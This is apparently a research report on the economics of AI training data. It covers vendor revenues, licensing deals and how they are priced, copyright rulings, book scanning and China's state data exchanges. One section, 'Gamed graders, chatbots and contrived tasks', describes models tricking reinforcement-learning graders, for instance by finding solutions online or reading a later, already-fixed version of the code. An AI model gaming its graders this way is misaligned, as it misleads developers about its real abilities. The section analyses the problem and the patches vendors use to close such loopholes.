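The best financial evidence concerns Mercor. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

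These figures are consistent with Kan and colleagues' report that Mercor's workforce logged 2.5 million hours in the second quarter. At $100 an hour, pay would total about $250 million, which implies revenue of about $380 million for the quarter, a plausible share of the half-year total.

Mercor's claims about the size of its workforce need more caution. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had valued the company at $20 billion, and described a network of more than five million paid experts. The hours logged in the second quarter equal about 4,800 full-time jobs, or an average of half an hour for each of five million people, so most of the network must have done little or no work that quarter.

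Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion in annual revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January, The Information reports, citing two people who know its finances. Kan and colleagues put revenue at Surge, another large vendor, above $1 billion, and at Fleet, Mechanize and AfterQuery, three young companies that build training environments, at around $100 million each. Investors have also backed Snorkel AI, a training data provider, which raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation (Deutscher, 2026).

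Estimates of the whole trade vary widely.

- Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), puts payments to vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding developers' own data work, but gives no source.
- *Feeding the machine*, a press article from December 2025, says that no good statistics exist and reports rough estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion in 2025.
- 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that the leading developers' data budgets will exceed $10 billion in 2026.
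- Cai (2026), in *State of Data*, gives $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each developer, without establishing what that includes.

Depue's $7 billion is plausible as a rough figure. The six vendors above have a combined revenue of about $4.3 billion a year, and dozens of others also sell data. Cai's figure is hard to reconcile with vendors' revenue unless it includes much more than their fees.

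China's share is small. The country's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which cites Forbes. 虎嗅网 gives a lower figure for the core Chinese budget for advanced data, no more than about 2 billion yuan ($300 million), probably because it counts a narrower range of data.

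Depue also forecasts that developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. This forecast is much less certain than the $7 billion figure. Depue calls growth of more than tenfold reasonable, but tenfold growth from $7 billion would give only $70 billion. Reaching $100 billion in four years would require growth of 94% a year. Mercor expected to grow at about that pace in the second half of 2026, but few industries sustain it for four years.

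The forecast depends mainly on Depue's argument that gaps in data coverage limit what models can automate, so developers should spend on data on the same scale as compute. They currently spend far less on data. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than Depue's estimate for all data vendors in a year.

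### How far the training carries over

How much data developers need to buy depends on whether training a model on one kind of task makes it better at others. The public evidence on this is mostly opinion. Forethought thinks that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. One founder of a company that builds reinforcement learning environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't carry over as well to other abilities.

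A direct test of whether skill carries over between fields would train two copies of a model with equal compute, one on commissioned accounting tasks and the other on existing coding tasks, then test both on legal or medical work that neither had practised. What AI companies buy is poor evidence of this. OpenAI's purchase of hundreds of website copies might mean that skill on one site doesn't help much on another, or that a model needs variety before its skill carries over. Kourabi and Patel credit purchased environments with much of the improvement in two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But their examples, making slides and spreadsheets, are tasks that such environments train directly, so they don't show that skill carries over.

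Wide transfer is also hard to test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 public benchmarks cover only 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a standard list of American occupations, or about 5%. Mercor sells such tests, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap.

If skills did not transfer between tasks at all, developers would have to buy training tasks for each of the 18,797 tasks on the same list. At $2,000 per training task, buying 100 for each would cost about $3.8 billion, roughly half of Depue's estimate for one year. Buying 1,000 for each would cost $38 billion, and developers would have to replace many of the training tasks as models improved and working methods changed.

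### Gamed graders, chatbots and contrived tasks

The people Barber and Denain consulted consistently ranked resistance to cheating as the most important quality of a task. In a coding task, a model might search for the solution online or read a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Difficult tasks are the most vulnerable. If a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and tricks the grader in another 2%, half of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If it solves the task honestly half the time, the same rate of cheating accounts for only 4% of rewarded attempts. Vendors repeatedly test and repair tasks to close such loopholes.

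Contractors can also cheat by using chatbots to do the work, and one researcher asked how a developer can be sure that they don't. If they do, the developer pays expert rates for synthetic data, and the chatbots' mistakes may end up in the expected solutions.

Subcontracting makes this harder to control. 虎嗅网 describes an order worth 5 million yuan, about $740,000, that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of items were carefully made and the rest were padding. A buyer who checked only the start of the delivery would have found nothing wrong, but a random sample of two items would have included padding more than 99% of the time. Random checks work only if the reviewer can recognise padding, so buyers also compare models trained with and without the data.

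Those comparisons can mislead if they rely on public tests. 虎嗅网 reports that some vendors sell training data drawn from the same sources as well-known benchmarks, which can raise a model's score without making it much better at other tasks.

Even a task with an honest author and a sound grader may not resemble the real job. Kan and colleagues point to a task in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, that asks for a travel itinerary and gives more than 1,000 words of instructions. In a real office, the hard part would be finding those details in emails, messages and websites. Experts who have to make tasks difficult for a model often write equally artificial ones. Many copied websites are also too buggy to be useful. Tasks drawn from recordings of real work are more realistic, but they date quickly. Kan and colleagues say that a good coding task in July 2026 would have the model direct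 several other AI agents, a way of working that didn't exist seven months earlier.

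## Licensing data from its owners

Much of the text that developers want already exists but belongs to someone else. Licensing it usually costs far less than commissioning an expert to write something similar, and can give developers access to news archives, forum posts and books that crawlers can't reach. There is no standard price. Developers have paid or offered from about $10 to $5,000 for the right to train on a book, and the law accounts for more of that gap than the quality of the books.

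### Why data is hard to sell

A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, and anyone who can examine all of it can also copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call this the verification paradox. Sellers therefore show samples, but buyers suspect that the samples are better than the rest. Buyers then offer less than good data is worth, which gives the owners of the best data the most reason not to sell.

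A buyer also can't tell from examining the data whether the seller has the right to sell it. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% left out licence information. Of the datasets that did state a licence, more than half stated the wrong one.

The same data is also worth different amounts to different buyers. Suppose a publisher offers 10 billion tokens to two developers, and one already has 80% of the text from old crawls while the other has none. The first developer gets only 2 billion new tokens, so at the same fee it pays five times as much per new token. The publisher seldom knows what a buyer already has. Quartz (2026) notes that when publishers signed deals in 2023 and 2024, the buyers knew far better than the publishers how much they needed the text.

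Because data can be copied, sellers can sell the same archive many times. Each sale reduces the advantage that the next buyer gains over competitors, so exclusive rights cost more.

### Four ways to set a price

An owner can value data by starting with the cost of producing it again, as China's accounting rules for data do. That cost is easy to document, but it can be far above what anyone would pay. A newspaper that published 200 articles a day, each 800 words long, for 40 years has about 3 billion tokens of text. Paying experts $100 an hour to write that much would cost around $230 million, nearly as much as OpenAI agreed to pay over five years for all of News Corp's titles. Cost is more useful for estimating the most a buyer would pay, because nobody will pay much more for a text than it costs to get it another way.

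Comparable sales show what buyers have paid. This is the easiest pricing method to defend in a negotiation, but few prices are available because 57 of the 73 public deals that Jia and colleagues collected gave none. The published prices also vary widely. HarperCollins licensed books to Microsoft at $5,000 a title, whereas an executive at the publisher Packt says AI companies now offer about $10 a book for a permanent training licence, according to *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, an article on the Chinese business news site TMTPost.

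Valuing data by expected income means forecasting what it will earn and discounting later payments. At a 10% discount rate, $50 million a year for five years totals $250 million but is worth about $190 million today. The forecast is the hard part. Publishers often base it on the income they lose when chatbots answer questions that once sent readers to their sites. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that this leaves out what the text contributed to the model's general abilities. That contribution is real, but nobody can trace a chatbot's revenue back to one newspaper in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

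The remaining method measures the data's effect on a model. Jia and colleagues propose training small models with and without a sample of the data, then extrapolating the difference to a full-size model. Suppose the tests suggest that a collection improves a model as much as 1% more training compute would. The collection is then worth up to $5 million to a developer whose training run costs $500 million, but only up to $50,000 to one whose run costs $5 million.

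This is the only method of the four that directly accounts for what the buyer already has, and it seems the best one for a large purchase. However, results from small models can lead the buyer to choose the wrong data, as Microsoft AI found when its science-heavy mixture fell behind in a larger model. If two collections overlap, whichever the buyer tests first will look more valuable. The seller also has to hand over a sample, or let someone both sides trust run the test and report only the scores.

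### Direct licences

The largest known payments come from contracts between one owner and one developer. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 91 public deals by June, 48 of them with news publishers. OpenAI had signed 24. In the same article, a former Meta dealmaker guesses that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would make the public list a poor guide to the whole market.

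Most of the terms below come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. The Taylor & Francis terms are from Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*.

| Owner | Developer | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, in cash and credits for OpenAI's services |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
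| Dotdash Meredith (magazines) | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year, plus a variable fee |
| Taylor & Francis (academic publishing) | Microsoft | More than $10 million at the start, plus recurring payments through 2027 |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher |

Some of this money pays for uses other than training. Many contracts also let a chatbot look up current articles when it answers a question, and Media and the Machine finds that deals for live access or attribution rose from two in 2023 to 18 in 2025. The German publisher Axel Springer received a one-off payment for training on its archive, but most of its money from OpenAI comes from an annual licence. Some owners now sell only live access. Princeton University Press, for example, lets AI research tools retrieve selected books but withholds the right to train on them (Lorica, 2026,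 *Something changed in how AI gets fed*).

Company accounts suggest that licensing brings in a small share of revenue even for the owners with the best-known deals. Reddit's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026), of which $847 million came from advertising (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). The other $48 million or so, about 5%, includes data licensing. News Corp's revenue for the year to June was $9.03 billion (AdNews, *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'*, 2026), so an average of $50 million a year from OpenAI would be about 0.6% of its revenue.

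The largest buyers of licensed data could afford to spend more on it. The deals with published prices in Jia and colleagues' collection add up to $677 million, much of it spread over several years. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) argues that licensing can't grow much because AI companies are losing too much money to afford it. More likely, spending is low because developers have cheaper ways to get most of the text.

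### Marketplaces and payment per crawl

Most data owners are too small to negotiate with OpenAI. More than a dozen companies now offer to collect money for them, according to Brookings, including the startups TollBit and ProRata as well as Cloudflare and Microsoft. These data marketplaces detect AI crawlers, block those whose operators won't pay, and pass on the fees from those whose operators do. Google has its own payment pilot, which Southern (2026) compares with the others in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*.

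Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, still in closed beta, is the simplest licensing arrangement. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and the standard web code for "payment required". The crawler receives the page only if it accepts the price. The owner can charge as little as $0.001 a page, and Cloudflare bills the AI company and pays the owner.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* that an owner can check every charge under the scheme against the site's own records, but that a million fetches at the minimum price earn only $1,000 before Cloudflare takes an undisclosed share. A crawler that keeps a copy also pays only once, however often the developer uses the page afterwards. Cloudflare hasn't named any crawler that pays, and there is no public evidence of significant revenue.

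Cloudflare is moving towards payment per use. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* explains that a crawler might fetch a page once and an AI service might then cite it in thousands of answers, so the number of fetches is a poor measure of the page's value. In one experiment, the search company Ceramic.ai pays when a publisher's page appears in its results. Owners depend on buyers to count honestly, because Cloudflare's Pay Per Use pays for the uses that buyers report (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

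Both schemes need machine-readable licence terms. Lorica reports that owners can increasingly set different rules for crawlers that gather training data, build a search index or act for a user, and the payment code adds a price. Like robots.txt, these terms matter most when a network enforces them. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*).

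So far, demand is clearest for fresh pages. In Southern's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI pays for hints about which pages have changed. These hints help a chatbot give current answers but add little to the stock of text for pretraining.

### Buying and scanning printed books

A developer can also buy a printed book and scan it without asking the publisher. Anthropic did this on a large scale from early 2024, in a secret programme called Project Panama. *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* (Goldin, 2026) quotes an internal document that describes the programme as an effort "to destructively scan all the books in the world". Workers cut off the spines, fed the loose pages through high-speed scanners and sent the paper for recycling. TMTPost reports that the company spent tens of millions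 of dollars on millions of books in about a year, which suggests very roughly $10 a book.

Other companies have since placed similar orders through ISBNdb, a book database business that keeps its buyers' names secret. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI companies are buying up old books* that orders range from 1,000 to a million books. ISBNdb advertises books printed before 2022 as free of AI-generated text. Buyers seem to care little about subject or price. One bookseller's sales rose from about 20 books a week to hundreds.

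SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) finds almost no reliable evidence for the stories, prompted by the programme, about scanners destroying the last copies of eighteenth-century books. One list of 3,001 titles that reached a Dutch bookseller was mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. Nearly all the orders TMTPost describes were for books with an ISBN, a system that dates only from around 1970. Obscure local histories from recent decades are more plausibly at risk, but nobody can check this because the buyers publish no lists.

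Books add a useful but limited amount of text. At 130,000 tokens each, two million books hold 260 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web. ISBNdb's catalogue lists more than 111 million books. Scanning one copy of each would yield about 14 trillion tokens, but many are different editions of the same work.

### What a trillion tokens would cost

The last column compares these routes by price per trillion tokens. The book figures assume 130,000 tokens per book. The web page figures assume 1,750 tokens per page, the average implied by the estimate of the indexed web.

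| Basis | Price | Cost of a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writing at $100 an hour | 7.5 cents a token | $75 billion |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 a book | $38 billion |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | About $3,000 a book | $23 billion |
| Recent licence offers | $10 a book | $77 million |
| Used copy, before scanning | $5 a book | $38 million |
| Payment per crawl, minimum price | $0.001 a page | $0.6 million |

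If a developer keeps only 20% of the web text it fetches, the last figure rises to about $3 million. Even so, the most expensive book licence costs more than ten thousand times as much per token as the cheapest web page.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers because it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement covers roughly 500,000 works, or 65 billion tokens, at about $3,000 per work. It compensates owners for past copying and doesn't include a licence to train future models, so the figure isn't a market price, though people often cite it in arguments about what a book is worth as training data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that the settlement also requires Anthropic to delete the files.

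The threat of a trial determined the amount Anthropic paid. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, so 500,000 works could in theory have cost $75 billion. Anthropic paid 2% of that. A buyer and seller negotiating without a lawsuit would have had no reason to start from either number.

### How court rulings set the price

The most a developer should pay for a licence is roughly the cost of getting the text without one plus the expected cost of being sued, as long as the text adds that much value to the model. Court rulings largely determine the expected legal cost.

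In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. TMTPost reports that the ruling also covered scanning books the company had bought, but not its downloads from a pirate library of about seven million books. Under the ruling, a developer can lawfully get a book for about $10, which may be why licence offers are now about $10 too.

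Another California judge also ruled for an AI company that month but warned that such copying will often be illegal (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, November 2026). Neither decision binds other courts. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance of having to pay $3,000 a book for training on scanned copies. The expected legal cost is $150 a book, so a licence is worth up to about $160. If the chance rises to 50%, a licence is worth up to about $1,510. A change in legal risk can greatly raise the price of a book even if its value for training stays the same.

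On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it wasn't fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a rival legal database. The Rio Times notes that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training chatbots this way is fair use. But it strengthens the position of owners whose data would train a direct competitor, such as publishers of legal and medical reference works.

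Several large cases remain open. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, 2026) reports that the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. In July 2026, Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over the training of its Gemini models. TMTPost reports that publishers had allowed Google to use their books for limited purposes, including Google Books, and say this permission never covered training. If the publishers win, old contracts could matter as much as copyright law.

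### Who is left out

Fixed fees are hardest on small developers. A licence costing $60 million a year may be a minor expense for Google, but few new companies could pay it, and the data would add much less monetary value to a cheap model. New companies also lack the old crawls that established ones hold, and even at the minimum crawl price they would have to pay about $29 million to fetch enough pages for 10 trillion usable tokens.

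Nobody negotiates with small owners, and the automatic payments they receive are tiny. If ten developers each fetched all 50,000 pages of a local newspaper's site at the minimum price, the newspaper would earn $500. Brookings finds that local, indigenous and non-English media are effectively absent from the market, which leaves gaps in what licensed data covers.

Large deals often don't pay the people who wrote the text. Of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list, only seven pay the original creators. *Le Monde* is an exception, giving its journalists 25% of its AI revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to the union.

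Collective bargaining may help. According to Everything-PR's *The Publishers Who Took the Deal*, the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, reached an agreement on behalf of its 2,200 members in March 2026 with the AI company Bria that splits revenue equally. A study for the European Parliament recommends statutory licensing, according to Brookings. A regulator would set the royalties, and developers could use any work the scheme covers. This would give small developers access and small owners an income, but owners could lose the right to refuse. A committee of Britain's House of Lords prefers to keep that right and opposes a copyright exception for training.

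Some of the most useful data isn't for sale at any likely price. Depue argues that the missing knowledge about how people do their jobs is largely inside companies, in private records or employees' heads. A model could learn from a bank's files how its analysts build and correct a forecast, but the developer would then sell that skill to every other bank. One reader of his essay replied that most large companies will insist that AI suppliers keep none of their data, and will switch suppliers if they suspect one of keeping it. Depue suggests that developers could buy whole companies for their records, or persuade others to stop deleting theirs in case they decide to sell later.

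## Trading data on state-run exchanges

China's government is trying to bring company and government records to market through data exchanges, most of them state-owned. Sellers register data products on an exchange, reviewers check them and buyers purchase them. China had 48 exchanges by the end of October 2023, according to the State Council, its cabinet. The exchanges have made it easier to show that a dataset comes from a lawful source, but they seem to have added very little text for training language models.

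### A dataset's path through an exchange

Suppose a Chinese publisher wants to sell 50,000 repair manuals, about 2 billion tokens of text, to companies that train language models. The procedure varies between exchanges, but *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023) describes the usual steps.

1. Registration. The exchange registers the publisher as a seller, and each buyer as a company with a named legal representative. Government departments can sell too, as Conventus Law notes.
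2. Proof of lawful source. Under China's Data Security Law, the exchange must have the seller explain where the data came from. The publisher might show its contracts with the manuals' authors.
3. Compliance and quality review. When Weiyan Tech, a supplier of AI infrastructure, listed products in Shenzhen, a law firm wrote a legal opinion, a standards institute assessed the quality of the data and a third organisation valued it. The exchange then reviewed their findings.
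4. Pricing. The seller makes an opening offer. The exchange or an outside agency then sets a reference price, based on what the data cost and what a buyer might gain from it. Most listings in Guiyang carry a price, while Shenzhen leaves it to negotiation.
5. Contract. The exchange displays the product with its intended uses, reviews the buyer's qualifications and sometimes introduces the two sides.
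6. Delivery. The buyer gets a file, access through an interface, or permission to run a computation on data it can't see.
7. Audit record. The exchange confirms the deal and keeps a record of the source, the parties and the transfer. Some exchanges use a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, to trace each product back to whoever holds the rights.

The form of delivery greatly affects how a language-model developer can use the data. A file gives the developer a copy of all 2 billion tokens to filter and train on. An interface answers one query at a time, which suits a bank looking up individual borrowers. With protected computation, the buyer's program runs on the data and the buyer sees only the results. In federated learning, for example, a developer sends a model to the data, trains it there and takes back only the changes to its parameters.

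With protected computation, a developer could test the manuals before buying them but couldn't copy them. It looks much less practical for a full pretraining run, because the developer would have to train on someone else's machines and couldn't read the text to check for errors. Hoffman (2026) reports in *Databases Centralized for AI Development* that officials nevertheless want the exchanges to move from selling files towards offering interfaces and fuller services.

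### Three rights in place of ownership

Chinese law doesn't settle who owns data. A delivery app's order history, for instance, comes from the app, its customers and its restaurants, and all of them can use it at once. Ordinary property law, which assumes one owner who can exclude everyone else, fits this badly. A policy document of December 2022, known as the Data Twenty Articles, set the question aside and named three narrower rights:

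- the right to hold data resources that a company has lawfully collected or obtained
- the right to process and use data, for example by cleaning or analysing it
- the right to manage data products, which includes selling or licensing them.

Different companies can have different rights over the same material. For example, a publisher could let a data company turn its manuals into questions and answers. The data company could then have the right to sell the finished dataset but no claim on the manuals. The Guiyang exchange issues a separate certificate for each right.

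In *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, compares the arrangement to urban land in China. The state owns the land, and people and companies trade the right to use it. China has had decades to settle how land rights change hands, but He and Arcesati found in 2023 that the exact scope of the three data rights was still unclear. The Commission adds that data collectors can't be sure the rules will last, and that the people whose activity produced the data get little of the money.

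In July 2026, the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, published trial guidelines for registering these rights. Authorised reviewers examine how a company collected or processed its data and then confirm its right to hold, use or manage that data. Before that, registration depended on local rules, such as those the Shenzhen exchange issued in 2023.

Some cities are also experimenting with registering data products as a form of intellectual property, as China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026) describes. Shanghai had received 1,518 applications and issued 1,097 certificates by the end of February 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's data product IP registrations surpass 1,000* (2026). A certificate shows that officials have accepted a claim, and a product can have one without being sold.

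A certificate also leaves some legal risk with the buyer. The publisher may lawfully hold the manuals even though its authors never agreed to let anyone train a model on them, so the legal opinion has to cover copyright separately. Personal information is even harder to deal with, because everyone whose details appear in a dataset must consent before a company passes it on, and can later withdraw that consent. The only sale of personal data that He and Arcesati found on an exchange was by a recruitment site in Guizhou, which sold job seekers' CVs after removing identifying details and shared the revenue with them. A company that wanted to sell millions of customer-service conversations would have to do this on a far larger scale.

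### How the exchanges grew

China's first data exchange opened in Guiyang in 2015, under private control, with a target of 20 billion yuan in annual trade. In 2020 it handled less than 5 million yuan. Dozens of other early exchanges did little better. They took a commission for introducing buyers to sellers, but offered no agreed way to establish rights to the data, set prices or settle disputes. The state later took full ownership of the Guiyang exchange.

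A second wave of exchanges began in 2021, when new laws on data security and personal information made it clearer what companies could trade. Beijing and Shanghai opened exchanges that year, and Shenzhen and Guangzhou followed in 2022. The state controls nearly all the new exchanges. Most have dropped commissions and charge for membership and services instead, and Shanghai's doesn't aim to make a profit.

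The Data Twenty Articles provided the legal basis for the second wave. One of their aims, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is to improve "the quantity and quality of data factors of production supplied". China has officially counted data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, since 2020. The National Data Administration, set up in 2023, took over promoting data trade, while a separate regulator remained responsible for security. In May 2024, 24 exchanges agreed to adopt common names, procedures and security measures.

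New official guidelines made AI training data an explicit priority in February 2026. Cheng (2026) reports in *China to boost AI-focused data trading* that they encourage trade in high-quality datasets for AI, including by barter. A company can exchange data for services, orders, models or a place to try out a product, or contribute it as capital to a joint business. For instance, a hospital could let a developer train a model on its scans in return for the finished model. OpenAI's deal with News Corp is similar, as OpenAI pays partly in credits for its services.

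Barter helps when neither side knows what a dataset is worth in money. But it will make trading volumes harder to interpret, because someone has to assign a yuan value to deals in which no money changed hands.

### Testing the reported volumes

The Commission reports that the share of China's data trade made through official exchanges or registered with them rose from under 5% in 2021 to about 20% in 2024. It also cites estimates that the whole market exceeds 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) a year. A 20% share would be about 40 billion yuan, but the largest exchanges each report only a few billion.

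| Exchange | Trade in 2023 (yuan) | Cumulative total (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 5 billion | Not given |
| Guiyang | 2 billion | 5 billion by August 2024 |
| Beijing | 2 billion | 4.5 billion by June 2024 |
| Shanghai | 1.1 billion | 2.5 billion by June 2024 |

Part of the gap comes from mixing years. The 20% share is for 2024, but the estimate of 200 billion yuan dates from January 2026. Tang (2025) reports in *2024年全国数据市场交易规模超1600亿元* that the official estimate for 2024 was just over 160 billion yuan. A 20% share of that would be about 32 billion. Tang also reports that trade on exchanges doubled in 2024, which implies about 16 billion in 2023.

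That is roughly what the exchanges themselves reported. The four in the table add up to 10.1 billion yuan for 2023. Guangzhou had traded up to 2.5 billion by the end of that year, and the 40 or so smaller exchanges could account for the rest. Growth in 2024 also looks fast enough. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025) puts the exchange's cumulative total at nearly 10 billion yuan by the end of 2024. If both Beijing totals are right, the exchange recorded about 5.5 billion in six months, more than in its first three years.

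The 20% figure is therefore consistent with the exchanges' own reports, but it is much less clear that the exchanges brought about the deals it counts. Two companies can agree a sale privately and then register the contract with an exchange, perhaps to get a certificate or a compliance review. The title of Beijing's announcement refers to "registered transactions", and the Commission warns that sources often report totals without specifying whether they include such deals. No published figures separate these deals from the ones the exchanges brought about. The exchanges' real share would be 10% if half of the 32 billion yuan came from private deals registered afterwards, and 4% if four fifths did. In the latter case, the apparent growth since 2021 could be mostly a change in record-keeping.

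Some of the trade may not be genuine. Fu and Zheng (2025), of Fudan University, write in *Why Have "On-Exchange" Data Trading Institutions Performed Poorly?* that some institutions with little real trade inflate their figures by "transferring" or "padding" transactions. Exchanges have a motive to do this when their local government sets them a target.

It is also a mistake to add annual figures to cumulative ones. Adding the largest figure for each exchange in the Commission's full list gives about 37 billion yuan, but most of those figures are totals since the exchange opened, so the sum does not confirm the estimate of 40 billion a year.

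The market estimate looks reasonable. Qiu's *我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* reports an official survey in which companies' sales of data products and services grew 39.8% in 2025. If the survey measures the same market, that growth would raise the market from 160 billion yuan to about 224 billion. Neither source gives the exchanges' share for 2025.

### How much of it is text for language models

No one seems to have published a figure for the share of exchange sales that is text fit for training a language model. The listings and sales that researchers have described suggest the share is small.

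The best evidence comes from Shanxi province, whose exchange specialises in data for AI. He and Arcesati counted 381 products there in 2023, of which 261 were related to AI. But 197 of the 381 were interfaces, so at most 184 were datasets that a developer could train on directly. The main uses were speech and face recognition, mapping and autonomous driving. The AI-related products also included some that weren't training data, such as a popular service that uses a trained model to compare two photographs of faces, for between 3,000 and 19,000 yuan a month.

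One Shanxi dataset does contain speech, in Cantonese, Sichuanese and Mandarin with a Taiwanese accent, recorded by 5,300 people talking to cars. If each person spoke for an hour, the transcripts would come to about 64 million tokens, or roughly 530 novels. That would add almost nothing to the size of a 30-trillion-token corpus, but it could improve coverage of these varieties, which people seldom write down.

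Elsewhere, most of the sales that He and Arcesati describe are of business records. Power companies sell banks an analysis of a firm's electricity use and unpaid bills to help them decide whether to lend to it. Shanghai's transport platform sells live parking information to mapping companies. A foreign hedge fund paid 5 million yuan for tags on Chinese news stories, showing which companies each story mentioned and whether its tone was positive or negative.

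The products most like pretraining text were on the Shanghai exchange's international board, which listed 28 products in 2023. One seller offered statistics, patents and encyclopaedic material, and another offered a cleaned database of patents from around the world. Such text is well edited, but patent offices already publish much of it.

Buyers' requests fit this pattern. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of datasets that local developers want, opens with material for training robots. This includes video of hands at work filmed from the worker's viewpoint, three-dimensional designs, and records of how hard a robot's gripper presses. The list shows demand, not sales, but if developers relied on exchanges for ordinary text, one might expect it nearer the top.

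Even a small share of this trade could matter for the supply of Chinese training text, depending on the price. If 1% of the 32 billion yuan in 2024 was spent on text, an invented share, that would be about $47 million. At $10 a book, the price in recent licence offers, this would buy about 0.6 trillion tokens, nearly half of the 1.3 trillion usable tokens estimated from the share of websites in Chinese. At $5,000 a book, it would buy only about 1.2 billion. Trading volumes in yuan are therefore a poor guide to how much text has been sold.

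The Commission argues that the exchanges matter because they aim at scarce data, such as industrial and operational records that never reach the internet. That is the right target, because such records could fill gaps in coverage. But the products on sale tend to summarise the records for a particular customer. For example, a bank can use an analysis of a factory's electricity bills to judge whether the factory is busy, but neither that analysis nor any other published example shows how operators run a factory.

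### Why most trade stays private

Most data in China still changes hands through private contracts, partly because of the quality of what the exchanges offer. The Commission reports that listings are often duplicated and poor, and that few transactions take place, so buyers have little reason to expect anything valuable or unique. Its figure of 85% for incomplete data describes the free data on government websites in 2023, not the products for sale on exchanges.

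Large technology companies have further reasons to stay away. They regard their data as a competitive advantage, and many have distrusted state-led schemes since the government began its crackdown on the industry in 2020. The audit records that reassure buyers also let the authorities see who is trading what. Hoffman points out that exchanges must also hand over data to the police and state security agencies on demand.

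Fu and Zheng attribute the poor performance to an immature market. One reason they give is that companies often exchange data as part of other business, so they have little need for a separate place to trade it. A 2022 deal on the Beijing exchange illustrates this. Holomatic, which develops self-driving software, recorded road scenes and sent them to the data company Speechocean, which labelled more than 100,000 video frames and returned them. This counted as a trade in AI training data, but Holomatic had supplied the data itself and was buying a labelling service.

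State bodies have made up for some of the missing private trade. Government agencies and state-owned companies accounted for most of the data sold in Guiyang as of 2023. He and Arcesati found that many of the deals the exchanges promote as successes involved state-linked companies brought together by officials. Weiyan Tech got a bank loan of 10 million yuan on the strength of products it had listed in Shenzhen, but the city government had instructed that the loan be made. Such cases show that the procedure works from start to finish, but not that companies would choose to use it.

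Defenders can reply that trading volume is the wrong measure of the exchanges' value. The Commission argues that legal checks, valuation and common standards make data easier to sell, even if most sales happen elsewhere. A publisher with a certificate of its right to sell 50,000 manuals can show it to ten buyers, none of whom has to use the exchange. On this view, private deals registered afterwards are a sign of success, because the companies wanted something the exchange provides.

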